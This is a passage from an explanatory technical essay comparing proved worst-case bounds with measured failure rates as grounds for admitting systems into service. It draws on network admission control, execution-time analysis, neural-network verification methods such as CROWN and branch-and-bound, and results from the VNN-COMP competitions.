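# Admitting AI systems into service on proved worst-case bounds or on measured behaviour

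## Two grounds for admission: a proved limit and a measured record

An admission decision either allows a particular version of a system to operate under stated conditions or refuses it. Aviation authorities make such decisions about flight-control software, medical regulators about diagnostic devices, and AI developers about their own models before release. They need grounds for expecting the system to behave acceptably. One ground is a hard bound, a limit proved for every input in a stated set, given stated assumptions. The other is a soft guarantee, a limit on how often failures occur, inferred from observation and held with a stated confidence. The difference matters a great deal for learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers were arguing about it long before anyone wanted to put a neural network into service.

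Network engineers worked through the choice between a proved limit and a measured record in the 1990s, on a problem small enough to check by hand. A link between two routers carries data at a fixed rate. An application that needs the link, such as an internet phone call, sends the router a request to carry its flow, the stream of packets it will send for as long as the call lasts. The router accepts or refuses each request through a procedure called admission control. Accepting too many flows makes packets queue up and arrive late or go missing on every call, including those already under way, while accepting too few leaves capacity unused when callers are being turned away.

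### Admission on the declared worst case

Hard real-time service guarantees that no packet will exceed a fixed delay. A router can guarantee this only if it has an upper limit on what each flow can send, so each sender must declare that limit in advance. Senders usually describe it with a token bucket, which has a rate r and a depth b. Tokens enter the bucket at rate r until it holds b of them, and each packet sent uses one. If the bucket is empty when a packet arrives, a filter drops or delays the packet. The flow can therefore send at most b + rt packets in any t seconds. The filter enforces this limit whatever the application does, so the limit does not depend on a forecast of the traffic.

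The router can compute the longest possible queue from these declarations. Suppose a link sends μ packets a second and serves all flows in order of arrival. The queue is longest when every flow empties a full bucket at the same time. The link then needs (b₁ + b₂ + …)/μ seconds to clear the backlog, and it never needs longer than that if the declared rates add up to no more than μ. A new flow with bucket depth b′ adds b′/μ to the bound. With several priority classes the algebra is longer, because the declared rates of the higher classes reduce the capacity left for the lower ones, but the principle is the same. Jamin and Danzig, in *A Measurement-based Admission Control Algorithm for Integrated Services Packet Networks*, reduce it to whether granting the request would let the network's worst-case behaviour break any delay bound.

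The drawback of worst-case admission is that it wastes capacity. Jamin and Danzig give the example of a source that declares 5 Mbps (megabits per second) but typically sends 1. Worst-case admission reserves all 5 for as long as the flow lasts.

A simulation by Breslau, Jamin and Shenker, in *Comments on the Performance of Measurement-Based Admission Control Algorithms*, provides figures for working out how much capacity worst-case admission wastes. It models a 10 Mbps link carrying something like telephone speech. Each source alternates between talking and silence, for 325 milliseconds at a time on average. It sends 64 kbps (kilobits per second) while talking, so it averages 32 kbps overall. It declares a rate of 64 kbps and a bucket one packet deep. Worst-case admission divides 10,000 by 64 and stops at 156 flows. If all 156 talk at once, they send 9,984 kbps, which fits on the link. On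 average they send 4,992 kbps, so half the link is idle on average. That half is reserved for the case where all 156 talk at once, which, for independent speakers, has a chance of one in 2¹⁵⁶ at any given instant.

### Admission on measured load

Many applications can tolerate an occasional late or missing packet. The audio and video conferencing programs of the early 1990s, for example, already adapted to delay. Such applications need only a soft real-time service, which aims for low delay and low loss without guaranteeing either for every packet. Without that guarantee to meet, the router can base admission on measurements of existing flows rather than on their worst-case behaviour.

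The simplest method is the Measured Sum rule. The router admits a new flow if r + L < uC, where r is the new flow's declared rate, L is the measured load of the flows already on the link, C is the link's capacity, and u is a utilisation target that the operator picks. The rule counts the new flow at its full declared rate because the router has not yet measured any of its traffic.

On the speech link with a 90% target, uC is 9,000 kbps and r is 64, so admission continues as long as the measured load stays below 8,936 kbps. That is the average load of about 279 flows, compared with the limit of 156 under the worst-case rule. The link can now lose packets, because the speakers exceed its capacity whenever more than 156 of them talk at once, and all 279 together would send nearly 18,000 kbps. With each speaker active half the time, the number talking averages 139.5 with a standard deviation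 of a little over 8, so the load exceeds capacity about 2% of the time. Most of these overloads cause no loss, since they are brief and the simulated link had a 160-packet buffer to absorb the excess.

The figure of 279 is a calculated upper limit. Real measurements fluctuate, and designers tend to bias the load estimate upwards, for example by counting each recent arrival at its declared rate for a while. When Breslau and colleagues ran the rule with a target of 93%, the link settled at 87.3% utilisation and lost 1.3 packets per million. With a target of 100%, utilisation settled at 93.7% and loss rose about four-hundredfold, to 534 packets per million.

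*A Measurement-based Admission Control Algorithm for Integrated Services Packet Networks (Extended Version)* (Jamin, Danzig and colleagues, 1997) had already compared worst-case and measured admission in simulations of a 10 Mbps link with similar speech traffic. The worst-case rule carried 144 flows at 46% utilisation. Measured admission carried 250 at 80%, and the longest delay in the run was 3 milliseconds, against a bound of 16. The gap was wider for burstier traffic. When sources sent packets back to back and reserved 512 kbps each, the worst-case rule admitted 18 flows and used 2% of the link, while measured admission carried 466 and used 62%.

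These runs contained no delay violations, but Jamin and colleagues had chosen the length of the measurement window separately for each simulation so that none would occur. They had no automatic way of choosing it on a live network. When they let sources with very long silences stay on the link indefinitely, a rather high share of packets missed the delay bound at a 90% target, and they had to lower the target to 70%. They acknowledge that formal proof can verify an admission algorithm for guaranteed service, whereas only experiments, on a real network or a simulator, can verify one that relies on measurement.

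Jamin and colleagues also say that measured admission depends on having many flows whose bursts fall at different times, which makes the total traffic much steadier than any single flow. With only a few flows on the link, the router has to go back to something close to the worst-case calculation. If all the flows burst together, as they might when every television channel covers the same event, packets will miss their deadlines, and the team knew of no way to prevent it.

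### Six algorithms and their loss targets

By the late 1990s there were many measurement-based algorithms, some based on probability theory and others, like Measured Sum, on common sense. Breslau and colleagues put six of them through the same simulations. In the speech experiment, requests arrived at random, 0.4 seconds apart on average, and accepted calls lasted 300 seconds on average. Each run covered 6,000 simulated seconds, of which they discarded the first 1,500, and they repeated each run with five different random seeds. Every algorithm has a parameter that controls how readily it admits calls. They varied this parameter across a range and plotted a curve of packet loss against utilisation for each algorithm. They then changed the traffic, using sources with ten times the peak rate and the same average, sources whose bursts and silences follow a heavy-tailed distribution (so that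 very long ones turn up regularly), an encoded copy of *Star Wars*, and a mixture of six source types.

At a given utilisation, all six algorithms lost about the same share of packets, and the mathematical basis of the admission formula made no practical difference. Tests that paired one algorithm's decision formula with another's load estimator showed that the small differences came mainly from the estimators. However, when flows declare different parameters, the algorithms admit different mixtures of them, and an algorithm that favours smooth flows loses fewer packets at the same utilisation. The paper treats this as a policy choice about which flows to serve, which seems right, but it also means that an algorithm can earn a good record by admitting flows that are easy to serve.

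The other finding matters more to anyone who wants to admit on measurement. An operator wants a good trade-off between loss and utilisation, but she also wants to choose a loss rate and get it. Only two of the six algorithms, Aggregate Traffic Envelopes and Measure, accept a target loss rate as an input. The table shows how many packets per million were actually lost.

| Traffic | Envelopes, target 1 per million | Measure, target 1 per million | Measure, target 10,000 per million |
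|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-like | 19 | 110 | 240 |
| Same average, ten times the peak | 31 | 170 | 200 |
| *Star Wars* | 550 | 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Heavy-tailed bursts | 13,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |

With a target loss of one packet per million, the actual loss ranged from 19 to 13,000 per million. Measure's loss depended on the traffic and hardly at all on the target. Making the target ten thousand times looser raised the loss on speech-like traffic only from 110 to 240 per million. Breslau and colleagues conclude that the parameters of all six algorithms are at best uncalibrated knobs, and that operators would have to watch the losses on their own links and adjust the parameters.

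Measurement is sometimes better than correct knowledge of the averages, provided that it continues after admission. An operator who knows the average behaviour of each flow can set a fixed limit on the number of calls instead of measuring. In tests on speech-like traffic, this fixed quota did better than Measured Sum, which lost between 50% and 250% more packets at the same utilisation. On heavy-tailed traffic, Measured Sum did better. The load there drifts up and down over long periods even when the number of flows stays constant, and a router that keeps measuring can respond to that drift, unlike a fixed quota.

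### The same choice in software timing

A computer that fires an airbag or moves an aircraft's control surfaces has to finish each calculation before a deadline. The engineer therefore wants to know the program's worst-case execution time, the longest it could take on the given processor over all inputs and starting conditions. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008) surveys methods for determining this time, which fall into the same two groups.

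Static analysis produces a bound on running time without running the program. No method can do this for arbitrary programs, because it would have to solve the halting problem, which is to tell whether a program ever stops and is unsolvable in general. Real-time programmers avoid this by giving every loop and every recursion a fixed limit. An analysis tool then maps the possible routes through the code as a graph of short blocks, and uses a model of the processor to calculate an upper limit tᵢ on the time that block i can take. In one common method, the tool then finds the execution counts xᵢ that maximise the sum of all xᵢtᵢ, subject to constraints such as that execution enters each block as often as it leaves it and repeats each loop no more often than its limit allows. This maximum is a true bound because the search leaves out no possible run. It is usually higher than the real worst case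 because the processor model is simplified and the search includes some runs that could never happen.

Most of the work goes into the processor model. On the Motorola ColdFire 5307, a program can run faster when an instruction is missing from the cache, a small fast memory. The processor guesses which way the program will branch and fetches instructions ahead of time. When the guess is wrong, a cache miss can hold up this fetching, which would have delayed the program more than the miss does. So an analyst can't assume the slowest outcome at each step and add up the times. The tool has to follow both the hit and the miss.

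The alternative is to time the program on a set of test cases. Wilhelm and colleagues describe this as the common method in most parts of industry when they wrote. The longest observed run is generally shorter than the true worst case, so engineers add a margin. *Overview on Static Timing Analysis*, a page from Hamburg University of Technology, gives 20% as an example and describes the approach as highly unsafe, because nothing guarantees that the test inputs include the ones that take longest.

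Nothing in the program determines the size of the margin, and an unobserved run can exceed the longest observed one by any amount.

Measurement still has advantages. It needs no model of the processor, and on complicated chips its estimate may be closer to the true figure than a static bound is. Wilhelm and colleagues point out that the true figure is usually unknown, so nobody can really check how close either one is. The more serious objection is that engineers put the longest measured run plus 20% into the schedule as though it were a bound, with no proof and no stated failure rate, whereas the operator of a soft service on the network openly accepts some losses.

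### The two claims written out

Let f be the system, x an input and f(x) the output. The two kinds of evidence support two different claims.

> Hard bound: for every x in X, the property holds of f(x).

> Soft guarantee: under profile D, the failure rate is at most p, with confidence 1 − α.

Both claims need a specification, a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. "The property" in the hard bound is that statement, and a failure in the soft guarantee is an output that violates it. The specification is easy to write for the link or the airbag controller. For the link, it is that a packet must arrive in time. Both claims also need an operating domain, the set of inputs and conditions for which the decision-maker admits the system. The set X in the proof should cover that whole domain, because the bound doesn't apply to any part outside X.

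Proving a hard bound requires a description of f that is accurate enough to reason about, and the bound is guaranteed only if every assumption in that description holds. The delay bound on the link depends on the filters working, and the execution-time bound depends on the processor model matching the chip.

The soft guarantee doesn't need a description of f, but it does need an operational profile, which gives the probability that each input or condition in the operating domain occurs in service. This is the D in the formula, and the observations have to be drawn from it. The losses under Tangent at Peak, one of the six network algorithms, depended heavily on D. At the same setting, Breslau and colleagues recorded losses of 9,800 packets per million on heavy-tailed traffic, 1,800 on speech-like traffic, and fewer than one in ten million on the *Star Wars* trace. Each figure would be a valid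 measurement but would mislead an operator whose link carried one of the other kinds of traffic.

The confidence 1 − α describes the testing procedure. A tester who repeats the whole procedure many times at 95% confidence will announce a limit below the true failure rate in at most 5% of cases. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular system's failure rate is within the announced limit. Together, p and α determine how many observations the tester needs.

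The rate p also needs a unit, such as failures per packet, per call or per hour. Jamin and colleagues deliberately left it out of their definition of soft service. They proposed that the provider and its customers set it by contract for periods of days or weeks, since a failure rate means little for a flow that lasts a few seconds. They add that a network required to guarantee that the rate never exceeded a given level would have to do the worst-case calculations that the soft service is meant to avoid.

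A hard bound on X implies a failure rate of zero under every profile confined to X. A low failure rate under D does not imply a hard bound, because a system with a failure rate of one in a million can still fail every time on a particular input if that input is rare under D. The input stops being rare if users' habits change or someone deliberately looks for it.

### False admission and false refusal

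Either kind of evidence can lead to a false admission, which lets in a system that does not meet the requirement, or a false refusal, which turns away a system that does.

Suppose a program has a deadline of 10 milliseconds and a true worst case of 9. If static analysis returns a bound of 12, the engineer rejects a program that would never have been late. Now suppose the true worst case is 11 and the longest observed run is 8. Adding a 20% safety margin gives 9.6, so the engineer admits a program that can miss its deadline.

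A valid proof rules out false admission, as long as the specification and the assumptions are right. Its characteristic error is false refusal, and how often that happens depends on the requirement and on how loose the bound is. Refusing the speech link's 157th caller is correct if no packet may ever be lost. If one or two lost packets per million are acceptable, the link could have carried more than a hundred further calls, all of which were falsely refused.

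Measurement produces errors of both sorts, and Grossglauser and Tse show in *A Framework for Robust Measurement-Based Admission Control* that they don't cancel out. In their basic model, a link without a buffer serves a large number of independent flows with identical statistics. The router estimates the mean and variance of the flows' rates from a snapshot, then admits as many flows as would be correct if the estimates were exact. When the target overflow probability is 1 in 100,000, the actual probability is about 1.3 in 1,000, more than a hundred times the target.

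The reason is that the traffic fluctuates both at the moment of the snapshot and after admission. If the flows happened to be quiet during the snapshot, the router let in too many. The two fluctuations are independent and equally large, so the variance doubles and the standard deviation grows by a factor of √2. If Q(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z, the actual overflow probability is Q(Q⁻¹(target)/√2). A target of one in 100,000 requires a safety margin of 4.26 standard deviations. Dividing by √2 leaves 3.02, so the actual overflow probability is about 1.3 in 1,000.

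The estimates in this model are unbiased, too high as often as too low, but the errors still do harm because a few flows too many raise the overflow probability by far more than a few too few reduce it. A bigger link doesn't help. Its estimates are more accurate, but it also runs closer to full, which leaves less room for error, and the two effects offset each other. A stricter internal target does help. It should be roughly the square of the target the operator really wants, which here comes to about one in a billion. Averaging the measurements over a longer period also helps, though it makes the router slower to respond to changes in traffic. The stricter target reduces false admissions, but it also lowers utilisation because the router refuses more flows.

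### When no declaration describes the worst case

Two features of the network example do not apply to a learned system, and the first is independence. Measured admission works on a busy link because a few hundred callers rarely all talk at once. Copies of one trained model are more like the television channels that all cover the same event. They share the same weights, the numbers fitted in training, so an input that makes one copy fail is likely to make the others fail too. Adding copies therefore does not steady the total number of failures the way adding callers steadies the total traffic.

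Network admission also relies on a declaration by each newcomer. Even the Measured Sum rule charges a newcomer its declared worst-case rate until there is traffic to measure, and a filter at the network's edge ensures that the declaration is true. The airbag program's counterpart is the loop limits its programmer wrote down. A learned system has no declared parameters that describe its worst behaviour. Its weights determine its response to each input, but they were set by training to do well on examples, and nobody can read the worst output directly from them. For some systems and some specifications, a neural-network verifier can compute a limit from the weights. Where it can't, the decision-maker has only the measured record, which on the first day of service consists entirely of tests.

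## How a worst-case bound is computed for a neural network

A neural-network verifier takes a trained network, an input set X, and a property that the output must have for every input in X. The ACAS Xu networks, a standard test case from aircraft collision avoidance, each take five numbers describing the state of the aircraft and compute five scores, one for each possible turn advisory. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. X could be a range for each of the five numbers, and the property could be that a hard left turn never gets the lowest score within those ranges.

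For an image classifier, the usual property is local robustness. The analyst takes an image x₀ that the network classifies correctly and lets X contain every image whose colour values each differ from those of x₀ by at most ε. With ε = 1/255, each colour value can move by at most one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The network is locally robust at x₀ if it gives every image in X the same class as x₀. To prove this, the verifier computes a lower bound over X on the correct class's score minus each other class's score, and checks that every bound is above zero.

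The verifier returns one of three answers. "Proved" means the property holds for every input in X. "Counterexample" means the verifier found an input in X that violates the property, which it returns with the answer. "Unknown" means the verifier ran out of time or its bounds were too loose to decide. A verifier is sound if it never returns "proved" for a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample.

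Testing can find a counterexample, but it can't realistically prove the property. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, X contains about 10¹⁴⁶⁵ images.

### Propagating intervals

The simplest networks alternate two operations. A linear layer computes y = Wx + b from its input x, where W is a table of weights and b is a list of constants. A ReLU, max(0, y), then replaces every negative number in y with zero. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the main ways to bound the network's output. Interval propagation requires the least computation of these.

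Suppose each input to a linear layer lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. Write W⁺ for the weights with every negative entry set to zero, and W⁻ for the weights with every positive entry set to zero. The limits on the layer's output are

> lower limit of y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
>
> upper limit of y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

A positive weight contributes least when its input is smallest, and a negative weight when its input is largest. The ReLU never decreases, so it maps an interval [l, u] to [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The verifier repeats these two steps layer by layer until it reaches the output.

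The final interval contains every output the network can produce on X, so the method is sound. It is often far too wide, as Vorobyov and Ilyushin show with two variables. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], and let

> y₁ = x₁ + x₂, y₂ = x₁ − x₂, z = y₁ + y₂

Interval propagation correctly puts y₁ and y₂ each in [−2, 2], but then puts z in [−4, 4]. Because x₂ cancels out, z equals 2x₁ and its true range is [−2, 2].

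Now suppose the requirement is that z is at most 3. The requirement is true, but the verifier can only show that z is at most 4, so it returns "unknown". Refusing the system for lack of a proof would be a false refusal caused by the analysis. The verifier reduces y₁ and y₂ to two separate intervals, which don't record that both variables depend on the same x₂. It therefore allows both to be 2 at once, even though y₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1 and y₂ reaches 2 only when x₂ is −1.

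### Bounding with straight lines

CROWN, a method that many current verifiers build on, keeps track of that dependence. It works backwards from the output, which it writes as a linear function of the previous layer, then of the layer before that, until only the inputs remain. In the example, this gives z = 2x₁ and the exact range.

The ReLU complicates this because its graph has a bend at zero. If a neuron's input is never negative on X, the ReLU passes it on unchanged. If the input is never positive, the output is always zero. Both cases are linear and need no approximation. Only a neuron whose input can fall on either side of zero, with l < 0 < u, causes trouble. Such a neuron is called unstable, and CROWN encloses its ReLU between two straight lines:

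> λx ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ u(x − l)/(u − l), with λ anywhere from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over [l, u]. The lower line passes through the origin with slope λ. To compute an upper limit on the output, CROWN substitutes the upper line wherever the ReLU has a positive coefficient and the lower line wherever the coefficient is negative. The result is a single linear function of the inputs, and its maximum over a box is easy to find.

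The two-variable example can be extended to include ReLUs. Let w = ReLU(y₁) + ReLU(y₂), with everything else as before. The true range of w is [0, 2], while intervals give [0, 4]. For CROWN, both ReLUs have l = −2 and u = 2, so the upper line is y/2 + 1. Then

> w ≤ (y₁/2 + 1) + (y₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

CROWN therefore proves that w is at most 3, which intervals could not do.

The lower limit depends on the slope λ. With λ = 1 for both neurons, w is at least y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. With λ = 0, w is at least 0, which is exact. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so a tool can try many and keep the best. A refinement called α-CROWN adjusts the slope for each unstable neuron, using the same kind of gradient search that trains networks. If the search finds poor slopes, the limit is loose but still valid.

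CROWN also needs limits on the input of every ReLU inside the network before it can draw the lines, and loose limits can make the final bounds much looser. Vorobyov and Ilyushin split digit-recognition networks across two graphics processors and, to save communication, used plain intervals for the neurons inside each split block. Compared with ordinary CROWN, the final bounds moved outwards by about 4 to 6 on a 256×4 network (four layers of 256 neurons) and by about 750 to 790 on the six-layer version. The six-layer bounds are still sound, but they are probably too loose to prove anything useful.

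A larger input set loosens the bounds because it makes more neurons unstable and widens the gap between the upper line and the ReLU at each of them. At x = 0 this gap is −lu/(u − l), which is 1 for the interval [−2, 2] and 10 for [−20, 20].

### Splitting until the question is settled

If the requirement is that w is at most 2.5, CROWN's upper bound of 3 is too loose to prove it. A complete verifier then uses branch-and-bound, which splits the problem into cases, computes new bounds for each, and splits again any case whose bounds are still too loose.

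Take y₁ first. If y₁ is negative, its ReLU outputs zero, so w = ReLU(y₂), which is at most 2. That case is settled. If y₁ is zero or more, its ReLU passes it on unchanged, and the line for the other ReLU gives

> w ≤ (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1

This can still be as high as 3, so the verifier splits the case again, on y₂. If y₂ is zero or more, w = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2. If y₂ is negative, w = y₁, which is also at most 2. The three remaining cases cover the whole input set, and w is at most 2 in each, so the verifier has proved the requirement.

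If the requirement were that w is at most 1.5, splitting could never prove it, because w = 2 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Verifiers also search for such counterexamples, often using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an input to bring the output closer to a violation while keeping the input inside X.

Splitting on neurons always ends in principle, because once the verifier has fixed every unstable ReLU as "on" or "off", the network is linear on each piece and linear programming can settle the question exactly. For networks with few inputs, a verifier can instead split the input ranges into smaller boxes.

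A condition such as "y₁ is zero or more" also narrows the set of inputs the verifier must consider. β-CROWN adds these conditions to the bound calculation through adjustable multipliers, without solving a separate linear program for each piece. A graphics processor can then bound thousands of pieces at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN, developed by a team led from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, combines all these methods.

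The computation can run out of memory before it runs out of time. Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the example of a layer with 4,096 inputs and 262,144 neurons, whose weights alone take up about 4 gigabytes. They found that during branch-and-bound, the adjustable slopes, one set for each neuron, used more memory than the weights.

### Why the running time can explode

The worked example had two unstable neurons and needed three cases. A network with n unstable neurons can need up to 2ⁿ cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good bounds eliminate most of the cases early, but there is strong reason to think no method can do so for every network. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, the paper that introduced Reluplex, an early verifier, proved that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete.

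The proof turns 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a verification problem. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause has a form such as "a or b or not c". One way to encode this is to give the network one input per variable, between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for false and 1 for true. For the clause above, ReLU(c − a − b) is 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. The sum of these terms, one per clause, is zero only if every clause holds.

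This works only if the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. To check this, the network computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, and adds the results in a second total. The property to verify is that the two totals are never both zero. A counterexample is a solution to the 3-SAT problem, so proving the property shows that no solution exists.

A verifier that could prove or refute any proposed bound on any ReLU network in polynomial time (time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size) could also solve 3-SAT in polynomial time. It could then do the same for every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Every known complete verifier can take exponential time on some networks.

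That statement covers the worst case across all networks, so an engineer cannot use it to predict how long her own network will take. The collision-avoidance networks, for example, are quite manageable.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. Because deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, there is no known way to confirm every true "proved" answer with equally short evidence, so users usually have to trust the verifier.

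### What verifiers have settled in competition

Since 2020 researchers have compared these tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew, leaving seven in the ranking. Each task, or instance, consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earned 10 points, whether it was a proof or a counterexample. A wrong answer lost 150 points, and "unknown" or a timeout scored zero. The organisers ran all the tools on rented computers of equal cost.

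Despite the heavy penalty, a tool that answered "proved" whenever it was stuck would gain points on average if more than 93.75% of those guesses were right. The organisers generally don't know the right answer in advance, so they treat a "proved" answer as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. A false "proved" answer that no tool refutes therefore earns 10 points.

α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The table gives the share of instances that the first- and third-placed tools solved on six of the 25 benchmarks.

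| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 99.5% |
| safeNLP, sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 90.6% |
| CIFAR-100, image classification | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% | 43.0% |
| TinyImageNet, image classification | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% | 51.5% |
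| VGGNet16, image classification | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 77.8% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% | 41.5% |

Verifying one property of the collision-avoidance networks once took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2025 three tools settled all 186 instances within a limit of 116 seconds per instance. But these networks and the safeNLP ones are very small. In safeNLP a language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the tools verify only the two-layer classifier that takes this list as input.

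The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the competition has about 1,800 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of its 18 instances and only 125 of the transformers' 200. Some of the properties for the large network were very narrow, with the narrowest allowing only a single pixel to change. The transformers have only two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification easier, but they contain operations that are harder to enclose between lines than a ReLU.

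These percentages also don't measure the share of all images a tool could verify. The transformer benchmark excludes images for which a simple attack found a counterexample and images that a basic CROWN-style method could already prove. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks also leave out the easy proofs. The tools would presumably solve a larger share of an unfiltered set.

Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The Relusplitter benchmark makes networks harder to verify by rewriting them so that more of their neurons are unstable, without changing their outputs. The verifier α,β-CROWN solved 78% of that benchmark. An engineer who had to admit networks on proof alone might therefore accept the original network but refuse the rewritten one.

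Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the next edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers presented the results in Lisbon in July 2026. They ranked 13 tools, and α,β-CROWN won again. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track instances (94%), though almost a third of those instances came from the tiny safeNLP networks. On CIFAR-100, the share it solved rose from 64.5% to 80%.

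SuperSimple, one of the new entries, gives an idea of how much branch-and-bound contributes, because it searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without ever splitting the problem. On ACAS Xu it proved 54 properties, whereas the three tools that solved the whole benchmark each proved 139.

The 2026 report also includes a larger trial on six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Konstantin Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. Of the 60,000 runs, 2,994 timed out. The worst result was for a wide network on which α,β-CROWN certified 60.3% of the test images and ran out of time on another 14.3%. The true share of images that the network classifies robustly is therefore between 60.3% and 74.6%. If the requirement were 70%, it would be impossible to tell from this result whether refusing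 the network was a mistake.

### When the verifier is wrong

The mathematics behind CROWN guarantees that its bounds are true, but a verifier is a program and can have bugs. Competition designers have built benchmarks to expose them. SAT ReLU, by Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, encodes 100 random 3-SAT problems as networks, much as described above. Manino knows which half of the problems have a solution, so the correct answers are available in advance.

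SoundnessBench, a benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team, is built with counterexamples that the usual gradient attacks are unlikely to find. Every property in the 2025 edition was deliberately false, so any "proved" answer was probably due to a bug. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 50 instances, but the benchmark is not a neutral test of its own team's tool. NeuralSAT found 30 and returned "proved" on 12, while CORA found none and returned "proved" on 18.

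Whether those 30 false proofs were penalised depended on how the organisers handled rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, and the rounding errors depend on the hardware and the order of the calculations. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. They therefore scored the competition twice, once with an exact check of each counterexample and once with a tolerance of one in a million. The 30 false proofs on SoundnessBench earned full points under the exact check, but each received a 150-point penalty when the tolerance was applied.

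CIFAR-100 shows the same effect. Under the exact check, the tool NNV came first with 190 "proved" answers and no counterexamples. α,β-CROWN got credit for 29 counterexamples on the same 200 instances, so the two tools must have contradicted each other at least 19 times. Once the organisers allowed the tolerance, they counted 19 of NNV's answers as wrong and it dropped to last place. (NNV includes a method for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees.)

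SobolBox, which works by sampling, made the most errors in 2025. It spreads test points evenly over the input set, runs the network on them, and uses an optimiser to push the most extreme outputs further. It then treats the range of outputs it found as the full range. Unlike interval propagation, which makes the range too wide, sampling can only make it too narrow. If SobolBox found a largest value of 1.9 for w in the worked example, it would report that "w is at most 1.95" holds, although w can reach 2. An engineer who schedules a program around its longest observed run makes the same mistake. Sarthak Das, who developed SobolBox, describes its "holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

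The competition's table of incorrect results or missing counterexamples lists 437 cases for SobolBox with the tolerance, of which 403 were on safeNLP, 33 on SAT ReLU and one on ACAS Xu. Under the exact check, the count is 55. The other 382 were all "holds" answers on safeNLP that the organisers accepted under the exact check but rejected with the tolerance. The benchmark tables do not show whether the 55 were false "holds" answers or violations reported without a valid counterexample.

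The 382 were almost certainly real errors rather than an artefact of the tolerance. The exact check accepted 795 of SobolBox's "holds" answers on safeNLP, but α,β-CROWN proved only 433 of the 1,080 properties and returned counterexamples for the other 647. Four more tools each found between 636 and about 645 violations, with PyRAT matching the 647. So nearly half of the accepted "holds" answers were false. In an admission decision, each false answer would have led to a wrongful admission based on an apparent proof.

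Ladner and colleagues describe a problem with allowing a tolerance. Relaxing the conditions changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample that violates only the relaxed version. For 2026 the organisers required the input of a counterexample to lie exactly within X. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of one in ten thousand, the tool still earned its points, but the organisers did not penalise other tools on the basis of that counterexample. This rule protects correct proofs but also leaves some false ones unpenalised.

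Rounding affects proofs as well as counterexamples. Many verification methods analyse a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but the network in service rounds at every step, so a property that holds by a tiny margin in the analysis could fail in service. PyRAT's developers say that its calculations on an ordinary processor allow for rounding, but not every tool does this.

The 2026 table of incorrect results or missing counterexamples lists 955 cases for the new tool Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, two for SobolBox and one for α,β-CROWN. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. The table has no entry for vibecheck, which came second overall with 3,108 instances solved. A team at Stony Brook University built vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant.

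A verifier's clean record on a few thousand instances is good evidence that it works, but not a proof. Anyone who admits a system because one of these tools proved a bound is therefore relying partly on the tool's measured behaviour. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof with every "proved" answer, so that a separate program could confirm it. Such a proof can be very long, since it may have to cover every case that branch-and-bound examined.

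## When a worst-case bound can be had

Every task in the verification competition comes with a network, an input set and a property already written down. An engineer deciding whether to admit a system has to write down the input set and property herself, and for many systems she can't. A useful hard bound requires five things. The property must have a formal statement. The input set must have a description short enough to reason about, such as a range for each input. The network must be small enough for the method. If the property concerns events outside the computer, the engineer also needs a model of how the surroundings respond to the system's outputs. Finally, the proof must apply to the version that will run.

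### Five numbers and a turn advisory

The ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks come close to meeting all five. Their inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing, its heading and the speeds of both aircraft. A range for each input describes a whole class of encounters, the property to be proved compares output scores, and the networks are small enough for current verifiers to handle.

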